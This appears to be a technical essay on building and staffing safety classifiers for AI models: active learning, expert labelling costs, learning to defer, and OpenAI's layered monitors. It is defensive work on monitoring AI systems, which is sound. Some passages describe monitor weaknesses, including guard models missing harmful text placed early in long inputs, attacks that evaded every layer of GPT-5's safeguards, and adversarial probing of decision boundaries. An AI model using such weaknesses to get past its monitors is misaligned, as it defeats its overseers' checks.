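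Long requests need a different search. Lek and colleagues put a harmful passage at different positions among harmless filler and found that several guard models did much worse when the passage came early in a long text. A developer can split long requests into passages, score each passage separately and send experts the requests in which one passage scores far higher than the whole request. This will miss requests that are dangerous only when their passages are combined.

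Once an expert confirms a miss, the developer can look for others by retrieving the low-scoring requests whose embeddings are closest to it, along with earlier requests from the same account. Misses often come in groups, as in Dasgupta's example, so these requests are much more likely to be harmful than a random low-scoring request.

The developer can also look for parts of the traffic that no expert has seen by clustering the low-scoring requests and sending experts one request from each cluster that has no expert labels. CoreSet similarly picks the case farthest from those already labelled. Most of these clusters will be harmless, such as requests about a new video game or a chemistry exam, but checking a whole cluster takes only one label.

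If these searches find 20 misses one month and five the next, the classifier may have improved or the searches may have stopped working, and only the random stream can show which.

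## How many labels active learning has saved

In the one-dimensional example from MIT's lecture, active learning needed exponentially fewer labels than random selection. In experiments on real text, savings have ranged from several hundredfold to almost nothing. Much of this range arises because some studies changed only how cases were chosen, while others also changed who labelled them.

### Google's ad-safety classifiers

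Google Research (2025) announced in August that it had cut the data needed to train a language model 10,000-fold in tests on detecting unsafe ads. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, a blog post by joejoe1313 with the same title as Google's, summarises the method.

A language model first labels a large pool of ads from a short prompt with few or no examples. The developer groups the ads labeled clickbait into clusters of similar ads, and does the same for the ads labeled benign. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps with a benign one, the model has given opposite labels to similar ads. Experts label ads from these overlaps, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the experts' labels. The process repeats until the model's agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, stops improving.

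Suppose two ads for the same supplement have almost the same wording, but the model labeled one clickbait and the other benign. Either one label is wrong or the policy's boundary runs between them, and an expert can tell which. This method can find mistakes that uncertainty sampling would miss, because the model may have been confident about both ads. However, if the model labels every ad of some kind benign, those ads have no clickbait cluster to overlap with, and the method won't send any of them to an expert.

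According to joejoe1313, Google needed 250 to 450 expert labels over five or six rounds, compared with about 100,000 labels from crowd workers, a 220- to 400-fold reduction. A model with 3.25 billion parameters agreed with experts 55% to 65% better when trained on the smaller set. This gain is relative, so a kappa of 0.30 would rise to between 0.47 and 0.50. The 10,000-fold reduction is an upper limit for production systems and would have left only ten labels here.

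Google changed the labellers and the choice of cases together, so its comparison covers only two of the four combinations needed to separate their effects:

| | Random cases | Selected cases |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd labels | About 100,000 | Not tested |
| Expert labels | Not tested | 250 to 450 |

If crowd workers and experts read the policy differently, a model trained on 100,000 crowd labels will learn the crowd's reading precisely and still disagree with the experts. Google scored both models by their agreement with experts, which favours the one trained on expert labels. Some of the gain therefore probably came from having experts label the ads, not from how the ads were selected. Training a third model on 450 randomly chosen ads labelled by experts would have shown how much.

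Either way, the result is encouraging for teams that can afford only a few hundred expert labels. At the 8.3 cents that Hakimi and colleagues paid per crowd label, 100,000 labels would cost $8,300. The same money would pay for 450 expert labels at about $18 each. A virologist who charges, say, $150 an hour would have seven minutes per case, which is enough to review a short request but not a long conversation.

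### A smaller saving in a filtered pool

Hakimi and colleagues could separate the effects of label source and selection because they tested most combinations. They had crowd workers and the language model GPT-5.2 label the same 5,000 TikTok comments for hostility towards immigrants, and set aside 1,200 for development and testing. They simulated active learning on the other 3,800 by revealing each comment's label only when the selection rule selected that comment. Each run started with 30 labels and added 50 in each of ten rounds, for a total of 530. They repeated every run ten times for each of four classifiers.

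The first three columns of numbers below give their results with human labels. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hostile and other comments. The last column is a rough estimate of how many randomly chosen labels it would take to score as well as 530 selected ones, assuming the score rises by the same amount each time the number of labels doubles.

| Classifier | 530 random | 530 selected by entropy | All 3,800 | Equivalent random labels |
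|---|---|---|---|---|
| German BERT | 0.695 | 0.714 | 0.740 | 1,200 |
| ModernGBERT | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.726 | 1,500 |
| GBERT | 0.690 | 0.706 | 0.735 | 1,100 |
| XLM-R | 0.702 | 0.704 | 0.725 | 630 |

Hakimi and colleagues call the advantage of active learning near zero. With human labels, its average effect over all ten rounds ranged from a gain of 0.026 to a loss of 0.007. But the classifiers improve so slowly with more data that even a gain of 0.02 may match the effect of several hundred more labels. For the three German classifiers, active learning may have halved the number of labels needed. This estimate is fragile because all four classifiers share one test set of about 1,020 comments, and differences this small could partly be due to chance.

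BALD, which selects the cases that a committee of classifiers disagrees on most, did worse than entropy for all four classifiers. With GPT-5.2's labels, it also did worse than random selection for all four. Hakimi and colleagues formed the committee by running a single network ten times with random parts switched off. This takes less compute than training separate classifiers but probably gives less useful disagreement. BALD has beaten entropy in other experiments, so a developer should try both on its own data before choosing.

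Random selection did well here partly because language models had already done much of the selection. Llama 3.3 screened the full collection of 277,902 comments for $2.42 and kept the 25,974 that concerned immigration. GPT-5.2 labelled 7,847 of these as hostile. Hakimi and colleagues then drew the 5,000 comments so that about 40% had that label.

If Llama missed no hostile comments, only 2.8% of the original collection was hostile. A random sample of 530 comments from that collection would include about 15 hostile ones, compared with about 212 in a sample of the same size from the enriched set. OpenAI's 2022 moderation study selected examples from raw traffic instead, and its selection method found far more harmful ones than random sampling did.

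Hakimi and colleagues therefore recommend improving the pool before refining the selection rule. A biology team could do the same by having a cheap model filter out requests unrelated to biology. But the filter may also remove biology requests whose wording hides their subject, and then no selection rule can send them to an expert.

### Labelling everything with a language model

At current prices, a developer can also skip selection and have a language model label the whole pool. GPT-5.2's 25,974 labels cost $43.30, about the same as 530 crowd labels at $44. Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels scored between 0.730 and 0.735, higher in every case than classifiers trained through active learning with human labels. These scores roughly matched those of classifiers trained on all 3,800 human labels, which cost $316.

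When humans and GPT-5.2 labelled the same 3,800 comments, the human labels gave scores 0.016 to 0.035 higher. In this task, about seven GPT-5.2 labels were as useful as one human label, and each cost a fiftieth as much.

The overall scores were similar, but the errors were very different. German BERT averaged 124 false positives and 87 false negatives when trained on the 3,800 human labels. When trained on all of GPT-5.2's labels, it made 243 false positives and 21 false negatives. It was also more confident in its false positives, so a system that sends only uncertain cases to reviewers would catch fewer of them.

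The errors came from differences in the labels. GPT-5.2 labeled a larger share of comments hostile than the crowd workers did in all 22 topics, even though it was instructed to choose "not anti-immigrant" when uncertain. On border control, GPT-5.2 and the crowd workers agreed on only 45% of comments. All 18 disagreements were over comments aimed at politicians or policy, such as a question about who had opened the borders. GPT-5.2 counted these as hostility towards immigrants.

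GPT-5.2 labeled 82% of the comments about Islam as hostile, while the crowd workers labeled 9% as hostile. Some of these comments attacked Muslims without mentioning immigration. The crowd workers first had to mark on their form whether a comment concerned immigrants or immigration policy, and if they marked "no", it could not be labeled hostile. GPT-5.2 got a single prompt without that step, so part of the difference may come from the form.

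The policy's owner has to decide whether such comments count. Once someone has written a rule for each of these two topics, GPT-5.2 could relabel all 420 comments on them for less than a dollar. Expert time would be much better spent writing those rules than labelling the comments one at a time.

A developer can look for such topics in its own data by comparing a few expert labels with cheap ones on each topic. In biology, a language model's labels might match those of virologists on vaccine questions, while the model labels every question about toxins as dangerous. A single accuracy figure for the whole domain would hide this error, and training on more of the model's labels would only make the classifier more confident in it.

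### Repeated hard cases and random subsets

Sreedhar and colleagues gained 0.5% by giving extra weight to hard examples, which is about as much as results vary between repeated runs of the same model. They reused labels they already had, so the result shows how much a classifier learns from seeing hard examples again, which is probably less than it would learn from new ones. When they instead applied reinforcement learning to the hard examples, some scores improved but the overall score fell.

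Their random subsets are better evidence of how many labels a classifier needs. A model trained on 5,000 random examples had an average F1 score of 0.842, while one trained on the full set of roughly 87,000 scored 0.841. Random selection reduced the labels about seventeenfold without lowering the F1 score. Some of Google's reduction may have a similar explanation, since a random few thousand of its 100,000 crowd labels might have worked as well as all of them.

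Longer training also reduced the number of labels needed. With the usual five passes through the data, 500 random examples gave an average score of 0.746 and 2,500 gave 0.828. With 50 passes, 500 examples also scored 0.828. A team with few expert labels should try longer training before asking for more labels, because computing time is usually cheaper than a specialist's. All of these examples came with written reasoning from a much larger model, so classifiers that learn from labels alone may need more examples.

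### Clustering and generated variations

An older experiment came closer to a live system than these simulations. Hassan, Sicilia and Alikhani (2024), in *Active Learning for Robust and Representative LLM Generation in Safety-Critical Scenarios*, collected about 14,000 Reddit posts and sorted them into self-harm, medical, legal, financial, emergency and harmless. Every classifier started with 150 random posts, and they compared four ways of choosing 100 more for a person to label. GPT-3.5 then wrote five variations of each of those 100 posts, and each variation kept the original's label.

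Selecting the most uncertain posts from each cluster did best overall. Averaged over five classifiers, F1 was about 4 points higher than with random selection, both with and without the variations. The results varied a lot. For RoBERTa, the strongest classifier, the gain was only 0.1 points without the variations but 4.4 points with them. Adding variations to randomly selected posts raised the average score by about 12 points, roughly three times the gain from selecting better posts.

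Hassan and colleagues also report that clustering found more examples of rare categories. Counting variations of the posts, it produced 30 emergency examples, compared with 12 for random selection. Each labelled post accounts for six examples, so the difference is five posts against two, which could easily be chance. Self-harm was common in their data because they took posts from forums such as one about depression. It made up 16% of the test set, a far larger share than in ChatGPT's traffic.

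### Getting more from each expert label

Semi-supervised training combines a few labelled cases with many unlabelled ones. In FixMatch, one such method, the developer makes two copies of each unlabelled prompt, one lightly altered and one heavily altered. If the classifier gives one label a high probability for the lightly altered copy, that becomes the provisional label. The developer then trains the classifier to give the heavily altered copy the same label, so that it learns to ignore differences in wording that don't matter.

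*Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation* (Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea, 2025) tested three methods of this kind on a public set of harmful and harmless prompts. With 2,000 labels, the best method reached an F1 score of 0.856, compared with 0.828 for ordinary training. Using all 77,013 labels gave 0.870. With 200 labels, the best method raised the score from 0.748 to 0.795, which ordinary training would probably need about 770 labels to reach.

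The methods did not help everywhere. On OpenAI's moderation test set, the score with 2,000 labels fell from 0.659 to 0.585. Dinută and colleagues suggest that more varied unlabelled data would help, because all of theirs came from one source.

They also gave the classifier equal numbers of harmful and harmless labelled prompts, which was possible because the labels already existed. If 0.02% of traffic is harmful, experts would have to read about five million random requests to find 1,000 harmful ones. Semi-supervised training therefore reduces the labels needed after someone has found the harmful examples, and finding them may be the most expensive part. It can also reinforce errors, because if a classifier rates a disguised request for a toxin as harmless with high confidence, that rating becomes a provisional label.

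The best results for prompts came from having language models rewrite them, replacing suspicious phrases but keeping the intent. Keeping the intent is harder in biology, where changing the organism or one laboratory step may change what an answer would enable someone to do. A virologist should check a sample of the rewritten requests before anyone trains on them.

#### Paired examples

An expert's reason for a label can be used to generate new examples. In *SAFETYPAIRS*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) started with unsafe images and written explanations of what made each one unsafe. A language model turned each explanation into an instruction for the smallest edit that would make the image safe, such as removing a weapon, and an image editor carried it out. The original and edited images then differ only in the feature that matters for the policy.

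Simple classifiers trained on 2 to 32 images of each class performed better on unseen real images when the edited images were added. Part of this improvement may come simply from having more images. Good pairs also took many attempts. An automatic check rejected 72% of the edits and people rejected 23% of the rest, which left about 22% usable.

The same idea should work for text, though the gain may not be as large. If a security specialist marks a request as harmful because the target is someone else's server, a language model can write a version in which the user owns the server. The specialist can check the pair much faster than two unrelated requests. This is another reason to ask experts to explain each label in a sentence.

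#### One verdict for a whole cluster

Reviewing near-copies as a group also saves labels. Fuxman, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, grouped similar ads, had a language model review one ad from each group, and applied its verdict to the rest. This method reduced the number of reviews more than a thousandfold and detected twice as many violations as an older kind of model.

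An expert's verdict could cover a cluster in the same way, but one wrong verdict, or one cluster that mixes two kinds of request, could mislabel hundreds of cases. Labeling by cluster suits ads because advertisers run many versions of the same ad, whereas two similar requests about a virus may need different answers. A developer should have an expert check a second case from each large cluster, preferably the one least like the first.

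#### Learning from user reports

A guardrail can also improve without retraining. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and gives it a growing memory of written rules. When users report mistakes, a language model turns their reports into general rules, for example that sharing public information is fine even for people in confidential jobs. If similar reports conflict, the system writes narrower rules for that area. When a new case arrives, the system adds the relevant rules to the guardrail's prompt.

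One report is weak evidence for a general rule, so the system keeps count of later cases that support the rule, s, and cases that contradict it, c. Its confidence in the rule is a low quantile of this distribution:

Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

With the 10% quantile, a rule with one supporting case and no contradictions has a confidence of 0.32, and a rule with ten supporting cases and no contradictions has 0.81. Both rules have been right every time so far, but the system can set a threshold that only the second one passes.

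In simulations on two privacy tests and one test of harmful tasks for AI agents, this method did better than other kinds of memory, and it held up when 20% of the reports were wrong. However, the simulations included reports of both wrongly blocked and wrongly allowed requests. In biology, a researcher whose question was wrongly blocked may complain, but someone who got dangerous help will not, so user reports will mostly train the guardrail to allow more.

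Kim and colleagues let developers set a higher threshold for rules that allow something than for rules that refuse it. For biology, an expert should also approve each rule that allows something. Reading one rule takes about as long as labelling one short request, and the rule may apply to thousands of requests.

### When selection pays

Choosing which cases to label helps most when harmful cases are rare and the pool is unfiltered. Once a simple filter has raised the share of harmful cases to about a third, as in the TikTok pool, a more sophisticated selection rule can add much less.

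Whether selection saves money also depends on the price of a label. If selection saves 700 labels, roughly the estimate for German BERT, it saves $58 at the crowd workers' price, which is less than an afternoon of an engineer's time costs. A selection system that costs $10,000 to build and run would then save money only if each label cost more than about $14. Labels from specialists may well cost that much, but labels from a language model will not.

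The benefit of selecting cases also depends on whether labellers can judge them correctly. If a case has even odds of being harmful, a label that is right 95% of the time supplies 0.71 bits of information, while one that is right 75% of the time supplies only 0.19 bits. It would take nearly four of the less reliable labels to supply as much information as one of the more reliable ones.

In the TikTok study, crowd workers agreed only moderately with each other, and just one of them labeled each training comment. Entropy selection picks the comments that people are most likely to label wrongly, which may be one reason it gained so little.

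Sometimes a classifier has stopped improving, and more labels of the usual kind won't help much, whether they are chosen at random or by active learning. The developer can check for this by retraining the classifier on half the existing labels. If the score barely changes, the developer should look for kinds of cases that the training data lacks, provided that the test set contains enough of them to show an improvement.

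Developers also replace their classifiers, and labels chosen for one model may be less useful for the next. Labels on randomly chosen cases carry less of this risk. But the evidence is fairly reassuring, since the posts Hassan and colleagues chose using one version of BERT usually helped the other four classifiers too.

None of these experiments used labels from virologists, psychiatrists or security specialists, so their savings are only a rough guide to what a developer should expect. Active learning helps most when harmful requests are very rare, labels are expensive and the pool of ordinary requests is huge, as in biology. Searching that pool for harmful requests should save a great many labels, but active learning will save fewer on borderline cases wherever biologists disagree about dual-use research.

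Self-harm is similar, since relevant messages are rare and clinicians often disagree about difficult conversations. In cybersecurity, the limit may be missing information. Picking the requests with the most uncertain classifier scores will probably send specialists more cases that don't show who owns the target. Adding the account's history to each request could save more labels than any change to the selection rule.

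## When to escalate a live case to an expert

The selection rules so far choose cases whose labels would improve the classifier. Live cases need a different rule because someone is waiting and the system has to answer or refuse. An expert should review a live case if the expert's verdict could change that decision and a wrong decision would have serious consequences.

Deciding live cases and training the classifier often require expert review of different cases. Suppose experts have already split 60–40 on fifty requests for the same kind of advice about toxins. Another verdict would improve the classifier very little, but a new request of this kind still needs a decision. A difficult request from last month may be a very useful training example, even though the user got an answer weeks ago.

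### The cost of a review

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, M the cost of a miss, F the cost of a false block and R the cost of a review. On average, answering without review costs pM and blocking costs (1 − p)F. Without experts, the system should block when p is above F / (F + M), the threshold given earlier, where the two costs are equal.

Assume for now that experts are always right. A review then replaces the expected cost of a mistake with the fixed cost R, so it pays when:

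min[pM, (1 − p)F] > R

Expert review is worthwhile when p is between R/M and 1 − R/F. Suppose the loss is 10,000 for a miss (M), 20 for a false block (F) and 5 for a review (R). Only the ratios between these numbers matter. The automatic rule then blocks when p is above 20/10,020, or about 0.002, and review is worthwhile when p is between 0.0005 and 0.75.

| p | Cost of answering | Cost of blocking | Cheaper automatic action | Saving from review |
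|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 2 | 20.0 | Answer | −3 |
| 0.0005 | 5 | 20.0 | Answer | 0 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 20.0 | Answer | 5 |
| 0.002 | 20 | 20.0 | Block | 15 |
| 0.02 | 200 | 19.6 | Block | 14.6 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 10 | Block | 5 |
| 0.75 | 7,500 | 5 | Block | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9,000 | 2 | Block | −3 |

Expert review is most valuable when the probability that a request is harmful is near 0.002, and about a third as valuable at 0.5. At 0.002, blocking stops about 499 harmless requests for every harmful one, so nearly every review lets a legitimate user through. At 0.5, half of the blocks are already correct. Choosing cases by information gained would instead favor those at 0.5, where a correct verdict supplies 1 bit on average, compared with 0.02 bits at 0.002.

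The saving rises steeply up to a probability of 0.002 and falls slowly above it, so a developer who doesn't fully trust the classifier's probabilities should favor cases with estimates a little above 0.002. A case with a true probability of 0.02 is still well worth reviewing, but one at 0.0002 wastes the expert's time.

These values of p are probabilities of harm, not raw scores. In the earlier calibration example, 40% of the training data was harmful but only 0.02% of traffic was. With the same correction, the review range of 0.0005 to 0.75 corresponds to raw scores from about 0.63 to 0.9999, and the automatic threshold is a raw score of 0.87. The lower limit is hard to verify because showing that a group of requests has a harm rate below 0.0005 takes about 6,000 expert labels with no harmful cases among them, or 20 weeks at 300 labels a week.

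Nobody can measure the harm from a biological catastrophe precisely, but the estimate affects only the automatic threshold and the lower limit for review. Raising the harm of a miss from 10,000 to 100,000 lowers both about tenfold and leaves the upper limit at 0.75. The harm also differs between requests. If the worst likely result of a port scan has a harm of 100, the automatic threshold for blocking it is 0.17, and review is worthwhile between 0.05 and 0.75. Using one fixed range for biology and cybersecurity would send experts the wrong cases in at least one of them.

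### When experts make mistakes

Now suppose an expert recognises a share r of harmful requests and wrongly marks a share f of harmless ones as harmful. If the system follows the verdict, the expected cost of a review becomes:

R + p(1 − r)M + (1 − p)fF

The table uses the same costs as before. An expert who is "95% accurate" here has an r of 95% and an f of 5%.

| Expert | Review pays from | Review pays up to | Largest saving |
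|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.0005 | 0.75 | 15.0 |
| 95% accurate | 0.0006 | 0.027 | 13.0 |
| 90% accurate | 0.0008 | 0.013 | 11.0 |
| 75% accurate | 0.0013 | 0.004 | 5.0 |

Even a 5% expert error rate lowers the upper limit on p, the probability of harm, from 0.75 to 0.027. Suppose p is 0.1 and an expert who is 95% accurate calls the request harmless. By Bayes' rule, p falls to about 0.006, which is still above the automatic threshold of 0.002. The system should keep blocking whatever the expert says, so the review wastes money.

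A second opinion can help with such cases. If two experts of this accuracy both call a request harmless, and their errors are independent, the system could reasonably answer it even if p was as high as 0.42 before the reviews. The developer would have to pay for both reviews, so it makes sense to require one clearance for a mildly suspicious request and two only for a very suspicious one.

Near the automatic threshold, a review saves about 20(r − f) − R. With these values, review is never worthwhile unless r exceeds f by at least 0.25. The clinicians in OpenAI's mental health review agreed on 71% to 77% of responses. If each case had one correct answer and the clinicians made independent mistakes at the same rate, 74% agreement would mean each was right about 85% of the time. That accuracy is high enough for review to be useful, as long as the policy determines the correct answer.

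### Waiting times and daily limits

The calculation so far also ignores how delay affects harmless users when the system holds a request until an expert reads it. A student with an exam tomorrow, for example, gains nothing from an approval next week. Suppose the delay adds a loss of 8 for a harmless user. The review range for a perfect expert then shrinks to between 0.0013 and 0.58, and the largest saving falls from 15 to 7. If the delay adds a loss of 15 or more, review is never worthwhile.

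Answering first and reviewing afterwards avoids the delay, but the expert can't retract an answer the user has already seen. This may be acceptable if causing harm requires many more answers, because the expert can still stop the later ones. It is a bad choice when a single answer enables most of the harm, as with a working exploit for a widely used program. In a self-harm case, delay can itself be dangerous, because a review queue that takes three days to clear can't help someone at risk tonight.

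Expert time is also limited. A team that reads 300 cases a week can review about 60 each working day. If more than 60 are worth reviewing, the developer should choose those with the largest savings. It can do this by raising the assumed cost of a review above its actual cost until the number of cases fits. The busier the team, the higher the assumed cost and the closer the reviewed cases should be to the automatic threshold. With a perfect expert, cases between 0.001 and 0.5 would go to review at a cost of 10. The range would narrow to 0.0015 to 0.25 at a cost of 15, and to 0.0019 to 0.05 at a cost of 19.

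Cases arrive throughout the day, so the developer has to set the escalation threshold from previous days' traffic and leave spare capacity for surges. If 70 cases reach the team each day and it reads 60, the backlog after 30 working days is 300 cases, or a week's delay. When the queue is full, each new case should get the automatic action with the lower expected loss instead of joining the queue.

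If some cases take much longer to review than others, the ranking should use savings per minute of review. A conversation that takes 40 minutes has to save four times as much as a request that takes 10 minutes to rank equally with it.

### Learning to defer

In the methods described so far, the developer trains a classifier first and then decides which cases go to an expert. In learning to defer, the developer trains the classifier and the router together, so that the classifier can be trained mainly for the cases it will decide alone. For example, a small classifier that can't see account records will never classify penetration-testing requests well. If security specialists can see the records, the developer should route those requests to them and use the classifier's limited capacity for other kinds of request.

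*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), by Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag, showed how to do this with only a sample of the expert's decisions. The network has one output for each label and an extra output for "defer", and together these add up to 1. For a training case with correct label y and expert verdict m, the simplest version of their loss is:

loss = −log s(y) − [m = y] log s(defer)

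The bracket is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not, so training raises the "defer" output only on cases the expert got right. Suppose 60% of one kind of request are harmful, and the expert judges 90% of all requests of that kind correctly. The loss is smallest when the outputs for harmful, harmless and defer are in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4 to 0.9. Scaled to sum to 1, they are 0.32, 0.21 and 0.47, so the system defers.

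Mozannar and Sontag proved that their loss is consistent, which means that with enough data and a flexible enough network, minimising it leads to the best possible division of work. Consistency does not guarantee good results from a few hundred labels.

This simple version counts every error equally, which would be a serious mistake for rare harm. If a request has a 0.2% chance of being harmful, a classifier that calls it harmless is right 99.8% of the time, while an expert may be right 95% of the time. The router would never send such requests to the expert, although the cost calculation shows that they are the most valuable to review. Mozannar and Sontag derive their method from cost-sensitive learning, which gives each action on each case its own penalty, and a safety team should use that more general form.

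*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) sets out a cost for deferral that includes the expert's own errors and a fee:

cost of deferring = a × [expert is wrong] + b

Here a is the penalty for a wrong verdict from the expert, and b is the cost of consulting the expert. Without b, the system would defer whenever the expert was slightly more accurate, however expensive the expert was. For safety, a should be much larger when the expert clears a harmful request than when they block a harmless one.

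The training data needs an expert's verdict and a correct label from another source. If the developer uses the expert's verdict as the correct label, the expert appears to be right every time, and without a penalty for deferring, the router learns to defer every case. Adjudicated cases supply both, because the panel's final label can serve as y and one reviewer's original verdict as m. This is another reason to keep the original verdicts.

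#### Several experts with limited time

When several experts are available, the router also has to choose which one to ask. A virologist may be excellent on viruses but mediocre on toxins, so the router needs an estimate of each expert's accuracy on each kind of case. Those estimates will be rough, since an expert may have labelled only a few dozen cases of a given kind.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) adds limits on how many cases each person can take. The limits apply when the system assigns cases, not during training, because people's availability changes. If a psychiatrist is on leave, the developer can set that person's limit to zero without retraining.

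Limits make it a mistake to give each case to its best reviewer in turn. Suppose a virologist and a general biosecurity specialist each have time for one more case:

| | Saving if virologist reviews | Saving if specialist reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine request | 14 | 12 |
| Virus-growth request | 13 | 3 |

Giving the virus-growth request to the virologist and the vaccine request to the specialist saves a total of 25. Swapping them saves only 17, even though it includes the largest number in the table, the 14 saved by giving the vaccine request to the virologist. A standard assignment algorithm finds the best combination quickly, even for hundreds of cases. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses the harder setting in which cases arrive one at a time and the experts vary.

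### Calling an expert or guessing

All of this assumes that the developer already has labels to train on. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2025) studies a system that starts with none. Queries arrive one at a time as embeddings. For each one, the system either pays an expert for the correct label or guesses, and it gets no feedback on its guesses. The lack of feedback is realistic for safety, because users rarely report misses.

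They measured regret, which is how much worse the system does than one that already knows every correct label. Their most cautious algorithm guesses only when a new query lies inside the region spanned by earlier queries with the same label. Suppose requests lie on a line from 0 to 10, and experts have labelled those at 1, 2 and 4 harmless and those at 7 and 9 harmful. The algorithm labels a request at 3 harmless without asking an expert, because it lies between two harmless ones. It asks about a request at 5.5, which lies between a harmless one and a harmful one.

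If each label covers one unbroken region and the expert is always right, this algorithm never makes a wrong guess. In one dimension, the expected number of expert calls for N labels and T queries is at most:

2N ln(T + 1)

With two labels and a million requests, that is about 55 calls. No algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

Real embeddings have far more dimensions, and with them the cautious algorithm sends almost every case to an expert. For the study's largest embeddings, which have 4,096 dimensions, it would need more than 4,000 labelled cases per label before a region had any volume. That is about 14 weeks of expert work for each label. The number of cases needed to cover a useful share of the space grows exponentially with the dimension.

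Réveillard and colleagues therefore added a less cautious version. It measures the distance from a new query to each label's region and guesses the nearest label if its region is at most k times as far away as any other. With k at 0.5, a request 0.2 away from the harmless region and 0.5 away from the harmful one counts as harmless, because 0.2 is less than half of 0.5. Setting k to 0 gives the cautious algorithm, and setting it to 1 stops the expert calls once every label has an example.

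The test used questions from the website Quora, sorted into 1,103 groups that each needed a single answer. A correct guess earned 1 point, an expert call lost 1 and a wrong guess lost 10. The adjustable version had the lowest regret, and its lead over the next best method, which called in an expert when its confidence margin was small, grew over time. Two methods that assigned questions to the nearest group centre lost points at a roughly steady rate. However, the comparison used the best value of k for each embedding model, and a live system has to choose k before the results are known.

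The penalties in that test were also much milder than those in safety. Under that test's scoring, guessing is better than asking when a guess is at least 82% likely to be right. In the biology example, the system should let a request through without review only if it is at least 99.95% likely to be harmless. The best values of k were quite high for the Quora questions, but a safety team would need a much lower k and would call its experts far more often.

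An expert's mistake would do lasting damage here. If an expert wrongly labels a request at 8 on the line harmless, the harmless region stretches from 1 to 8, and the algorithm may clear everything in between without further expert review. A policy change that makes old labels wrong has the same effect. A developer who uses this approach should send experts a few random cases from inside each region, even though those reviews are unnecessary in theory.

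The guarantees also require queries to come at random from a fixed distribution. Réveillard and colleagues show that against an adversary, any algorithm's regret must grow in proportion to the number of queries. The adversary keeps asking about the middle of the range the system hasn't yet settled, so the system must either consult an expert almost every time or keep risking a wrong guess. The calculation of 55 calls per million therefore applies to ordinary users, not to people looking for the boundary.

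### OpenAI's monitors and account reviews

Deployed systems usually put several automatic checks before expert review, and the cost rule explains why. If a reasoning model can reliably check a request at a cost of 0.01 on the same scale, the check is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above one in a million. Expert review costs 500 times as much, so only cases that remain doubtful after the automatic checks should reach an expert.

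OpenAI's 2025 system for GPT-5 already had Astra's two tiers, a topical classifier followed by a reasoning monitor, but its classifier detected only biology content. The system checked user messages, tool calls and the model's answers. The figures below first appeared in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), and OpenAI used the same monitors for GPT-5.

| | Recall | Precision | For every 1,000 true cases |
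|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | 0.960 | 0.737 | 960 caught, 40 missed, 343 false flags |
| Reasoning monitor, on hard cases | 0.838 | 0.647 | 838 caught, 162 missed, 457 false flags |

A true case for the topical classifier is a conversation about biology, and for the reasoning monitor it is a response that gives disallowed biological help. The topical classifier's 343 false flags do little harm because the reasoning monitor, the second tier, can clear them. The topical classifier's 40 misses matter more because those conversations never reach the reasoning monitor. OpenAI tuned both tiers for high recall over precision and accepted that they would sometimes block safe uses.

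The reasoning monitor's figures come from a deliberately hard test, which OpenAI built from attacks that had evaded an earlier version of the monitor and from cases on the line between high-risk and low-risk dual use. Recall on ordinary harmful requests is probably higher. Precision in real traffic could be much lower, though, because harmful answers are much rarer there.

OpenAI's biothreat experts come in at a later stage, working alongside automated systems to find and ban users who are trying to create a biological threat. They usually help decide whether to ban an account, rather than whether to show a particular answer. This avoids keeping every user waiting, and it fits OpenAI's view that an attacker would need repeated help over weeks or months. In one public test of GPT-5's safeguards, the system blocked people trying to get around them once every four messages on average. The UK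 AI Security Institute found an attack that evaded every layer, but OpenAI argued that anyone developing it would have triggered many flags and eventually lost the account.

Repeated flags on an account can make a review worthwhile when one flag doesn't. Suppose one account in 100,000 is malicious, and a malicious account is 20 times as likely as an ordinary one to trigger any given flag. If the flags are independent, the chance that the account is malicious is about 0.02% after one flag, 0.4% after two and 7% after three. With the costs used above, an expert should review the account after the second flag. Those values would be different for accounts, though, because wrongly banning someone does far more harm than wrongly blocking one answer.

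Flags from the same user are also not fully independent. A virologist working on a single experiment may trigger ten in an afternoon, all for the same innocent reason. The developer should count those as roughly one piece of evidence, or legitimate researchers will fill the expert queue. Conversely, if someone has a reliable way around the monitor, it will miss all ten of their requests.

#### The 2026 systems

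OpenAI's July 2026 safety report on GPT-5.6 gives the whole monitoring system's recall on the company's expert-validated test set, but not its precision.

| | Prompts | Answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The biology figures look better than those from 2025, but they don't show how much the monitor has improved, because OpenAI changed the test and measured the whole system this time. In September, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra's reasoning monitor as comparable to GPT-5.5's, and it had said the same about GPT-5.6's.

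In the cybersecurity row, checking both the prompt and the answer seems to have added very little. Assuming "overall" counts a case as caught when the system flags either one, two checks that missed cases independently would together have missed about 5%. They missed 19.4%, almost as many as the answer check missed alone. The same requests seem to get past both checks, perhaps because neither can detect whether the user has permission.

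In two of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, OpenAI also introduced a check on the model's internal activity while it writes. If this activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer and a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue. A false alarm then briefly delays the answer instead of blocking it, so the developer can set the detector to fire at a much lower probability of harm. OpenAI uses it for higher-risk cases.

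Only some of the accounts that cross a risk threshold in these newer systems get manual review. OpenAI can also respond without a ban by monitoring the account more closely, asking the user to apply for trusted access, or restricting the account's biological and cybersecurity capabilities. For accounts it considers higher risk, it can make Astra refuse most of the dual-use cybersecurity work that the standard policy allows.

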